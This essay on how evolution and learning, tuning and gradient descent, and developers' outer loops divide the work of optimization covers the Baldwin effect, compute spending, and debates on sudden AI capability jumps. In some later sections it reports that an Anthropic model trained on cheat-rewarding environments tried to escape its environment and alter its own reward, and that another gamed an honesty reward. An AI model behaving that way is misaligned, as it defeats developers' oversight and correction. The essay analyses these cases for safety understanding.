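*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations helps the organism, and having 19 correct connections is no better than having none. Evolution and learning both work toward this combination, which makes it easier to divide the bits of optimization between them.

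Each gene either fixes a connection as present or absent, or leaves it as a switch that the organism sets by learning. During its life, an organism tries random switch settings and stops if it finds the correct combination. Organisms that find it sooner have more offspring, which inherit their parents' genes but not the learned switch settings.

*Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (Belew, 1990) reports that the population had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, half of all genes were switches, a quarter were fixed correctly and a quarter incorrectly. A single incorrect gene made success impossible, however many guesses the organism had.

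The whole problem takes 20 bits. If an organism's genes fix ten connections correctly, they supply ten bits and leave 1,024 combinations for learning to search. The chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

Learning therefore supplies most of the remaining ten bits, but not reliably. It also gives organisms a reproductive advantage for being closer to the answer, which they would not have without learning. Each additional correct gene halves the number of combinations left to try, so the organism tends to succeed sooner and have more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

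Later, the same help from learning weakens selection. In Belew's account, an organism that succeeds after g guesses has a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. The table applies this formula to organisms with no incorrect genes.

| Switches left to learn | Chance of success | Average guesses used | Average fitness | Gain in fitness from fixing one more connection correctly |
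|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 985 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 62% | 639 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 6 | Nearly 100% | 64 | 18.8 | 3% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 2 | 19.96 | 0.1% |

An organism with six switches almost always succeeds and uses only a small part of its 1,000 guesses. Fixing one more connection would save it about 32 guesses, which would barely affect its number of offspring. When Belew repeated the simulation, about 30% of the genes were still switches after 500 generations.

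In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) dispute the usual interpretation of the simulation, which is that it showed the Baldwin effect, where behavior that organisms first had to learn later becomes genetically fixed. They argue that it showed instead that selection easily favors the ability to learn. The remaining switches fit that reading, but evolution did fix many of the connections, and evolution without learning never solved the problem.

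Learning's advantage also depends on whether one counts organisms or guesses. Hinton and Nowlan note that evolution with learning needed far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms. But 1,000 organisms can make a million guesses in one generation, and a million random guesses would find the answer about 61% of the time. Learning therefore reduces the number of organisms needed more than the number of guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this matters because a guess takes much less time and energy than producing an organism.

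### Four yardsticks

Bits selected are most useful for comparing searches over the same candidates with the same score, such as two tuning methods.

The amount of compute used is easier to measure, but it measures only effort, since a failed search uses as much compute as a successful one of the same size. It can also be unclear which level to assign the compute to, because a tuning run consists of gradient steps, which can be counted as tuning or as gradient descent.

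The information a loop receives at each step limits how well it can direct its next change. An accuracy measured on 10,000 images has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. A decision to accept or reject a change carries at most one bit. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with ten switches gets about 0.011 bits from each guess, because nearly every guess fails and a failure rules out only one of 1,024 combinations. A thousand guesses provide about 11 bits, close to the ten needed to identify the correct combination.

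A gradient contains a number for every weight, but it can't contain more information about the data than the batch that produced it. A loop may also receive information that it doesn't use. For example, random search doesn't use its earlier scores to choose which hyperparameters to try next.

The loss in performance when a level is removed comes closest to what people usually mean by its contribution, but measuring that loss requires choosing something to replace the level. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, in effect replaced gradient descent with random sampling among networks that fit all the training data. Finding such networks by guess and check would take far too long, so they used a method from physics to estimate how many there are at each test accuracy. Their networks were small, with weights that could take only two values.

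With 30 handwritten digits for training, a typical random network that fit them all had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so by this test gradient descent contributed 13.5 points. But an untrained network would get only about 10% right, more than 78 points below the trained one. The 13.5-point difference leaves out the work of finding a network that fits the training data.

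Removal tests can also count the same result twice, once for each of two levels. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution fails without learning. Without selection, the organisms would stay as random as they were at the start, each with less than a 0.1% chance of success. Removing either level eliminates almost all the performance, so the two losses add up to about twice the performance of the full system.

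*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* combines evolution with gradient learning. A reviewer asked for a control that removes selection and only repeats the cycle of training a network briefly and adding random noise. Without this control, the reviewer argued, it is unclear how much selection contributes beyond many short periods of training in a row.

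The measures can give conflicting results, as a hypothetical image classifier shows. A laboratory picks one of eight published training recipes, tunes its settings with 64 runs of 10,000 steps each, and trains the final network for 160,000 steps. Each step uses 100 images from ten classes. The final accuracy is 95%, but it would have been 93% with typical settings from the tuning range, 91% with a typical recipe from the eight, and 10% without training.

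| Level | Bits selected | Share of compute | Feedback per step, at most | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps in the final run | Unknown, but far more than 6 | 20% | 332 bits, from the labels of 100 images | 85 points |
| Tuning | 6 | 80% | 13 bits, from one validation score | 2 points |
| Choice of recipe | 3 | Almost none | 13 bits, from one published score | 4 points |

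Tuning uses the most compute, but removing it lowers accuracy the least. The choice of recipe represents half as many bits as tuning but contributes twice as much accuracy, because the recipes differ more in quality than the settings do. The ranking by lost accuracy also depends on what replaces the optimized choice. If the laboratory had replaced the tuned learning rate with one so high that training failed, removing tuning would have lowered accuracy by 85 points, as much as removing gradient descent.

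## Which level does the most work

In the hypothetical image classifier, tuning used the most compute, but removing gradient descent lowered accuracy the most. A level can also determine what a system aims at while using almost no compute, as when a developer changes one line of a reward function. People who argue about which level "does the most work" often fail to separate compute, capability and aims. Much of the argument is about a comparison with human evolution, which the AI researcher Quintin Pope criticized in a 2023 essay.

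### A billion steps of learning for one step of evolution

According to the comparison, evolution was an outer loop that produced brains, and brains then gained abilities much faster than evolution had added them. Gradient descent might similarly produce a learner inside a network, and that learner might gain abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, calls such a jump the "sharp left turn" when the AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behavior does not.

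Pope agrees that human abilities jumped, but he attributes the jump to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, and when they die, that learning is gone. Only their genes remain, slightly changed by selection. Pope assumes two brain updates a second and a generation of 20 years, which he considers conservative:

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

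He rounds this to 1.2 billion. Learning therefore takes more than a billion steps for each step of evolution, and nearly all the results then disappear.

Culture preserves some of what each generation learns. If one part in 10,000 survives in stories, tools and teaching, that is still worth about 120,000 brain updates per generation, so Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This assumes that a brain update stores as much useful information as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably stores more, but nobody has measured either quantity. Still, the two processes would advance equally fast only if a brain update stored about 120,000 times less than a generation of selection.

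Several readers objected that other animals also pass on what they learn. Some birds teach their young to find food and avoid predators, yet no bird species has built a civilization. Another reader pointed out that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. These objections weaken Pope's claim that culture fully explains the jump. They weaken the arithmetic less, because a species that teaches the same few skills in every generation doesn't accumulate anything. Why humans began to pass on more than they had received still needs explaining.

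Pope argues that AI developers avoid an inefficiency of evolution, which in effect trains millions of tiny learners for a billion steps each, makes one small change to the design and deletes them all. Developers instead put their compute into one large model and use small models to choose its settings. They do discard some earlier learning, because each new model usually starts from fresh weights, but each generation also uses far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one. Reusing that work perfectly would help a little, whereas culture let humans build on the billion steps of learning per lifetime that had previously been lost.

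Pope also cites MAML, whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as its outer loop, and the finding by Raghu and colleagues that most of the inner loop was unnecessary. That example is weaker than he suggests, because accuracy fell sharply without any inner loop during training.

### How much compute goes to the final run

Pope's argument about AI rests partly on a guess. He doubted that the total compute OpenAI used to tune GPT-4's architecture and training process matched that of the final run, let alone exceeded it by orders of magnitude. OpenAI had reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. If the tuning runs were also that small, that would support his guess, since OpenAI could have done 1,000 of the largest before matching the compute of the final run.

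SmolLM3 also fits the guess, because its main run took 63% of the reported processor-hours. The proportions look very different at larger companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went to the runs that produced released models. The last column below is calculated from their estimates.

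| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else, relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. To estimate the cost of final runs, Denain and Wu took models released about a quarter after the money was spent and converted their training compute into dollars:

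cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that training achieves. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour per processor, a run of 10²⁴ operations on processors that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second costs about $2.2 million. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu used ranges of 15–35% for utilization and $1.50–$3 for the hourly price, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

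MiniMax's share for final runs also depends on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, although 12.2% is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its reported spending covers computing services it bought from others but not hardware it owned.

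The OpenAI figure depends on press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the amounts for the last quarter of that year were projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI, which published Denain and Wu's analysis, assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The share for final runs would be 12% without that adjustment and about 7% if OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, which is a small part of the total in either case.

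GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 processors for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per processor-hour, running 60,000 processors for 120 days would cost about $346 million, compared with roughly $480 million for all the final runs.

These are shares of spending, and a dollar probably buys fewer operations in experiments than in final runs, because processors sit idle between trials and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's other R&D work had used its processors half as efficiently as the final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the operations. They would account for half only if they had been 9.4 times as efficient as the other work. At MiniMax, 3.4 times as efficient would be enough, which is more plausible.

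Besides tuning, the rest of the spending includes basic research, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Tuning would have cost more than final runs if it made up at least 11% of the remainder at OpenAI, 14% at Z.ai or 29% at MiniMax. That seems likely for OpenAI and Z.ai, where the threshold is low, but the disclosures don't confirm it.

The first half of Pope's guess therefore looks doubtful as a general claim about large laboratories, though he may still have been right about GPT-4, which is older than any of these figures. The second half holds up better, because even if every dollar outside the final runs had gone to tuning, spending on tuning would be less than ten times spending on the final runs, far below the billionfold disparity in evolution.

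Gradient descent can still use much of the compute in a large experimental budget, since most experiments consist of gradient steps. Generating synthetic data is an exception, because it runs a finished model without changing its weights. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because much of its compute goes to generating answers, which are then scored.

Anthropic's securities filing has newer figures but does not list final runs separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers in 2025, so training was about 60% of the two combined. The categories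 differ, so the change from 60% to 66% may not be a real trend. The 2026 figure also includes staff using Claude in their work, some of which is research and therefore part of the outer loop, even though it involves no gradient descent.

### What better methods add

A cheap experiment can lead to a discovery that improves every later run, so spending is an imperfect measure of how much each level contributes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with better methods can match one with ten times its compute. It concludes that the laboratory probably can't, and that compute is the biggest factor in which companies reach the frontier.

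The evidence is patchy. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while a speculative estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1 is ten times as high. Better methods may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek already knew that a model like o1 was possible. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute. Working from limited public information, a team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

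Once one laboratory has paid for the experiments, others can use the answer without repeating most of them. Companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

A method's contribution also depends on how much compute it is used with. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss falls with compute C as

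old method: C^(−0.05)  new method: C^(−0.06)

where C is measured in units of the compute at which the two methods do equally well. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Saving from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand units | 4 thousand | 4 times |
| 1 million units | 16 million | 16 times |
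| 1 billion units | 63 billion | 63 times |

The method is the same in every row, but a small laboratory would call it a modest improvement and a large one would call it a major advance. Most of the saving would not exist without the extra compute, so there is no neutral way to credit it to either research or scale. Other methods help less as scale increases. In tests by Wen and colleagues, for example, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew.

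The choice of benchmark also affects how much compute a technique seems to save. DeepSeek trained much smaller models on R1's outputs, a technique loosely called distillation. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. Judged by mathematics alone, distillation would seem to save far more compute than it does across a wide range of abilities. Epoch AI's weak guess is that, over a broad range, it cuts the compute needed several-fold, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap.

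Distillation also complicates Pope's contrast with evolution. He describes human culture as a kind of distillation, in which one generation provides better training data for the next. Language models now do something similar. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability. That is less than a two-thousandth of the amount of text SmolLM3 trained on. A new network can therefore start from random weights and still inherit much of what earlier networks learned.

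Finally, testing a new method at scale takes compute. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of it. Talent is also part of the explanation, since rich laboratories can pay researchers more. But if compute helps a laboratory find methods, and those methods make its compute more valuable, giving a single percentage for each level's contribution to capability would be misleading.

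### Does the human jump tell us anything about AI?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope that knowing the cause of one event doesn't stop it from being evidence about others. He thinks we would be less worried about AI if civilization had developed slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, so observing the opposite should make us more worried.

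Soares's argument assumes that some general feature of optimization causes sudden jumps. Pope replied that the human jump is strong evidence for such a feature if the jump would have been very unlikely without it. But Pope thinks the jump was almost certain anyway, because culture suddenly made use of learning that had been going to waste.

Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that the general feature exists, and suppose the feature, if real, would certainly have produced the human jump.

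| Chance of the human jump without the general feature | Confidence in the feature after observing the jump |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope is in the bottom row, where the observation changes nothing. Mowshowitz accepted that if the jump was inevitable, people should discuss what made it so and stop citing evolution, but he did not accept that it was inevitable. The objection about birds supports Mowshowitz, because if other species had culture for millions of years without a similar jump, culture alone did not make the jump inevitable.

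They also disagreed about the billionfold disparity. Pope had written that to reproduce the human jump, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose loss ignored human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer loop, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz asked why the ratio had to be a billion. He argued that the inner learner only needs to be better than the outer loop at the tasks that matter, with the outer loop too weak to control it. Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for a jump with the same cause as the human one, and had not claimed that nothing else could go wrong.

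Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting and improving their own training data. He thinks developers could study both in existing systems and that neither would free up as large a resource as culture did. Mowshowitz considers both very similar to humans teaching other humans. He suggested that many fast copies of a human-level researcher would speed up progress by orders of magnitude. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic doesn't test that scenario, because researchers there still used AI mostly as an assistant.

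### The genome as training code

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms and their relevance to AI, agrees with Pope that gradient descent is a poor match for evolution. In a later essay, he compares the genome to the code that trains a network. A genome specifies how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but not what an adult knows.

| In humans | In the comparison Pope criticizes | In Byrnes's comparison |
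|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | At most an automated search over a few settings or architectures |
| Genome | The network's weights | The training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | A learner inside the trained network | The training run |

In Byrnes's version, gradient descent is the inner loop, and people write most of the code. He used this view to reply to Pope, arguing that the AI field as a whole meets Pope's three conditions, even if no single developer does. Many groups start training runs whose loss doesn't measure human values. The outer loop consists of people copying and funding whatever does well on benchmarks, and Byrnes thinks it has billions of times less optimization power than the training runs. Developers also often finish a run before testing the model thoroughly for safety.

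The disparity in the number of steps is real, even if "billions" is a guess. SmolLM3 took millions of gradient steps but was only the third generation of its family. But in Pope's account, the disparity caused a jump only because each generation's learning had been lost. AI laboratories, by contrast, keep their code, data and papers, and they increasingly train new models on the outputs of old ones. Byrnes's reply is therefore a good reason to worry that the outer loop supervises training poorly, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden jump.

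Byrnes argues separately for a jump. Humans 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and nobody gave them better hardware or new training data. They went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. Byrnes says Pope explains how ideas spread but neglects how people judge them. When Byrnes wrote the essay, he thought publicly available models could generate ideas but could not select and accumulate them to any significant degree. Some research agents now do some of this selecting and accumulating. For instance, the agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues kept the models that scored well and trained new ones from them, though the researchers had supplied the tests.

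Pope answers that a system can improve itself only where it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones more reliably than it can produce good ones. Telling them apart is easy in chess and formal mathematics, where a program can check the result. It's much harder for scientific theories or military strategies, and a system that keeps training on its own flawed judgments will eventually get better at producing outputs it rates highly without getting better at the task. Byrnes responds that human mathematicians built their subject without proof-checking software, by judging which ideas made sense, and that their judgment improved with practice.

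In the comments on Pope's essay, Byrnes suggested that AI might take off suddenly once somebody got such open-ended learning to work, just as AlphaZero became superhuman at board games within days. Another commenter replied that any large, sudden improvement in methods would have this effect. A sudden takeoff would then depend on researchers going straight from methods that don't work to one that works extremely well, rather than finding several mediocre versions first. The recent history of machine learning can help us judge which is more likely, but evolution can't.

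### What settles the aims

Pope thinks language models get their values mainly from their training data, and that replacing the Adam optimizer with Lion would have very little effect on how nice a model is unless it prevented training from converging. If he is right, the choice of data affects a model's aims much more than the choice of optimizer, although both choices belong to outer loops and neither uses much compute by itself. Gradient descent performs nearly all the operations that put those values into the weights. Similarly, population-based training changed what the Capture the Flag agents were rewarded for by adjusting 13 numbers, while reinforcement learning did almost all the training.

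People often cite humans as a warning that an inner learner can end up with aims other than what it was selected for. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but few people care about fitness as such. Pope objects that each person learns from scratch, and that people today learn from different experiences than their ancestors did, so humans are not an example of a system learning one goal and then abandoning it in new surroundings. He compares ancient and modern humans to two training runs with the same code and different data.

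Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring, because if aims depend so heavily on the details of training, and developers keep changing those details, the next system's aims could also change. Pope was baffled by the objection and asked where else a system's aims could come from. In his view, programmers affect them only through the data, the training conditions and the learning algorithm. Both therefore treat the aims as depending on choices that people control, but they disagree about whether people can predict the results.

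Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary designer named Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev can't install that goal directly, so she gives them simpler drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and checks that the humans behave well in Africa. When she returns today, people still like sweet food, but they also have ice cream, birth control and drugs that suppress appetite. Her drives still influence what people want, but learning and culture have changed what satisfies them, and in some cases people have changed the drives themselves.

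Unlike Ev, AI developers can inspect a network, stop a run halfway and correct it, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. Pope emphasizes that they can also choose how often to intervene, while evolution never interrupts a lifetime of learning that is going badly. Byrnes agrees that supervision during learning could make a big difference. He is less confident in tests before release, because a system that keeps learning may discover options that neither it nor its developers had thought of during testing.

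## How goals at different levels combine or conflict

The choices that Pope, Mowshowitz and Byrnes argue about can affect the trained network in three ways. An outer loop can choose the settings for gradient descent, decide which trained weights to keep, or change the loss or reward that gradient descent optimizes.

### Settings, survivors and rewards

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give shorter answers. The developer can change a setting, such as which example conversations the chatbot trains on. The developer can also train ten chatbots in the usual way and keep the one with the shortest answers, or reward short answers during training.

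Keeping one chatbot out of ten is about 3.3 bits of optimization. If ordinary runs produce answers that average between 180 and 220 words, selecting the chatbot with the shortest answers will give an average of about 180, because selection is limited to what the runs produced. A reward for brevity affects every gradient step, so it could bring the average down to 20 words, though the answers might no longer be useful. Changing the training examples can also have a large effect, but this isn't cleanly separate from changing the reward, because new examples change what the loss measures.

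An outer loop's goal can shape a model by several routes. Hugging Face wanted a model that fits in a phone's memory, and it chose SmolLM3's settings accordingly. In population-based training of translation models, BLEU scores affected the models only by determining which weights and settings survived. In Capture the Flag, the outer loop also changed the reward. These routes can conflict. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the reward favored defecting, while copying weights favored cooperating.

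Even when a goal becomes the reward, the network may not adopt it as its own goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find, where cheating was often rewarded. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) puts the number of environments at 80. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack infrastructure and change its own reward function. But on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things only when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. The environments had rewarded high scores by any means,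 and the model seems to have learned a way of acting when it expects to be scored.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

The obvious reward to give a learner is the designer's own goal. For a learner with limited time, memory or foresight, another reward can serve that goal better. Finding it is the optimal reward problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined as follows:

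r\* = the reward r that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from the reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F is the fitness function, which scores whole histories. This is the same two-level problem, with a reward in place of the hyperparameters. The best reward depends on the agent as well as on F, so two agents may need different rewards even when F is the same.

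Ackley and Littman (1992) had already combined the two levels in a simulation, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, that tested whether organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Nobody supplied a reward, so evolution also had to produce the standard by which an organism judged its situation. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner, but their own agents have to learn during their lives the kind of judgment that evolved in Ackley and Littman's simulation.

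In one simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. If the food is five steps from the water and every move succeeds, the agent has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of still being able to eat when it arrives.

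The agent uses Q-learning, which in this version estimates the total future reward of each action. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step, so a drink that lasts ten steps is worth about 0.4, nearly as much as the 0.5 it gets for eating. Every reward that outperformed the best eating-only reward penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst didn't eat often enough.

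Given unlimited time, the agent would learn to drink first even if only eating were rewarded, because Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. The thirst penalty speeds up this learning by giving feedback right after the agent drinks, many steps before its next meal.

In a companion experiment, agents could open boxes, but food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of their lives. The best reward penalized hunger slightly less when an agent was next to a half-open box. Agents therefore spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and were ready when the food arrived. An observer who saw only the first half would have thought that they valued opening boxes for its own sake, and their reward did favor it even without food.

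### A bird that gets more for variety than for worms

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) connected this effect to the learner's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Their simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird knows where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can see a worm only when standing on it. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

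The obvious reward is one point per worm. Sorg and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. In the best reward they found, the bonus had a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. An action that the bird hadn't taken for ten steps therefore earned 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm.

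| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | About 116,000 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Rewarded mostly for variety | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded for the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. This is probably because the next worm never appears where the last one did, and the bird has no memory of where it last ate. It plans as if only its current observations mattered, so it can keep returning to a place where food once appeared. The reward for variety makes it search all the corridors, even though its model of the world still can't predict where the food is. The last row shows an agent with a better memory, which doesn't need this correction.

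In another version, the bird could see the worm, but reaching it might take eight steps, and the bird could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward was. One that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. For birds that planned between one and seven steps ahead, the best internal reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

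A reward tuned for a weak learner contains corrections for that learner's weaknesses, which could cause trouble for developers whose systems keep improving. If a bird became a perfect planner but kept its old reward, it would put variety ahead of worms, and its better planning would work against the designer's goal.

Some corrections transfer between environments. Sorg and colleagues also built agents whose models failed in particular places, such as a dark room or a spot in front of a giant fan, and found that the best rewards penalized going where predictions were unreliable. In the windy environment, agents given the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned for the windy environment and 0.0335 for a reward based on worms alone.

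Searching for a better reward also takes computation, because the designer must run the agent with many candidates. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues say that evidence that better rewards exist shows only "weak" mitigation of an agent's limits. They nest the search for good behavior inside a search for a good reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, instead adjusts the reward using experience from the agent's own lifetime. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) found that a team can do better when each member has its own reward than when they all share the team's.

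A difference between the inner and outer objectives is therefore not always a mistake. In all these experiments, though, the designer could measure the real goal and score thousands of simulated lives on it. Without that outer score, nobody would have known that a reward for variety produces more worms rather than fewer.

### A slow outer loop as a backstop

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a general reason to keep such an outer score. It argues that many systems have a fast inner loop that learns from convenient measures and a slow outer loop that depends on real outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or the number of offspring. The inner loop does most of the learning, but its measures may be wrong. The outer loop learns very little from each outcome, but it eventually removes whatever doesn't work.

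Branwen asks us to imagine running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. This feedback provides one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions, and it arrives years after most of them. A bankruptcy doesn't show whether the failure was caused by the accountant, the research budget or the location of the headquarters. Firms therefore rely on faster measures, such as the number of daily users. If that number rises while the firm loses money on every user, the managers will think they are succeeding until the firm runs out of money.

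The inner loop has the advantage of speed. Branwen cites a comparison on video games in which reinforcement learning with gradients needed a third to a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary method that compared only final scores. The Capture the Flag agents combined the two approaches, and selection on wins served as a check on what the agents learned through reinforcement learning.

The outer loop can improve a population, and not just remove failures from it, only if the survivors reproduce accurately. Branwen points out that companies differ and go bankrupt, but a successful company can't copy itself, and a division it spins off may have none of its strengths. That would explain why the average company seems little more efficient than one from 50 years ago, apart from its technology. Networks are much easier to copy, so population-based training can build on success in a way that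 a market mostly cannot.

The argument also assumes that the outer score measures what matters. Bankruptcy tests whether a company can pay its bills, and Branwen acknowledges that a monopoly or favorable regulation can keep a bad company solvent for a long time. Most outer loops in machine learning score candidates using validation data, benchmarks or votes. These scores are proxies too, so selecting on them may only replace one bias with another.

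### When the correction comes too late

An outer loop that serves as a backstop can work in the long run but act too slowly to prevent damage. Branwen notes that a company as large as Sears may take decades to die. Small errors last longest, since a company that loses 1% of its capital a year takes 69 years to lose half of it, while one that loses 30% a year takes about two. Such an outer loop removes large errors quickly but may hardly affect a modest bias in the inner loop before conditions change.

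In Branwen's account, pain brings the body's interests into decisions before damage becomes fatal. People who can't feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes often injure themselves without noticing. The physician Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned such patients of danger. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Earlier warning wasn't enough to protect patients because they could disconnect the system.

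Developers can act as a faster outer loop by watching a run and stepping in. According to Xataka, Anthropic did this in February 2026 during reinforcement learning for its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up warnings and qualifications, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

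That correction came in time, though it meant three days of training were lost. But later that spring, Anthropic was creating new training environments faster than it could check them. Warnings needing human attention piled up, and reviewers dismissed some real problems as false alarms. In April, the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Whether an outer loop can keep up therefore depends on both how good the checks are and how fast the inner loop moves.

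Evolution could also be slow because when one organism made a mistake, the others usually survived. A population of 20 networks has some of the same protection. A laboratory with one main run can fall back only on earlier versions of the same network. Those help only if the harm is still confined to the network, because discarding a deployed system's weights doesn't undo what it has already done.

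### Rejecting models that fail a test

Developers therefore want to catch misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, before releasing them. If they have a test that detects such models, they could use it to reject finished models or add a penalty for failing it to the training loss. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses have very different results, even though both select for models that pass.

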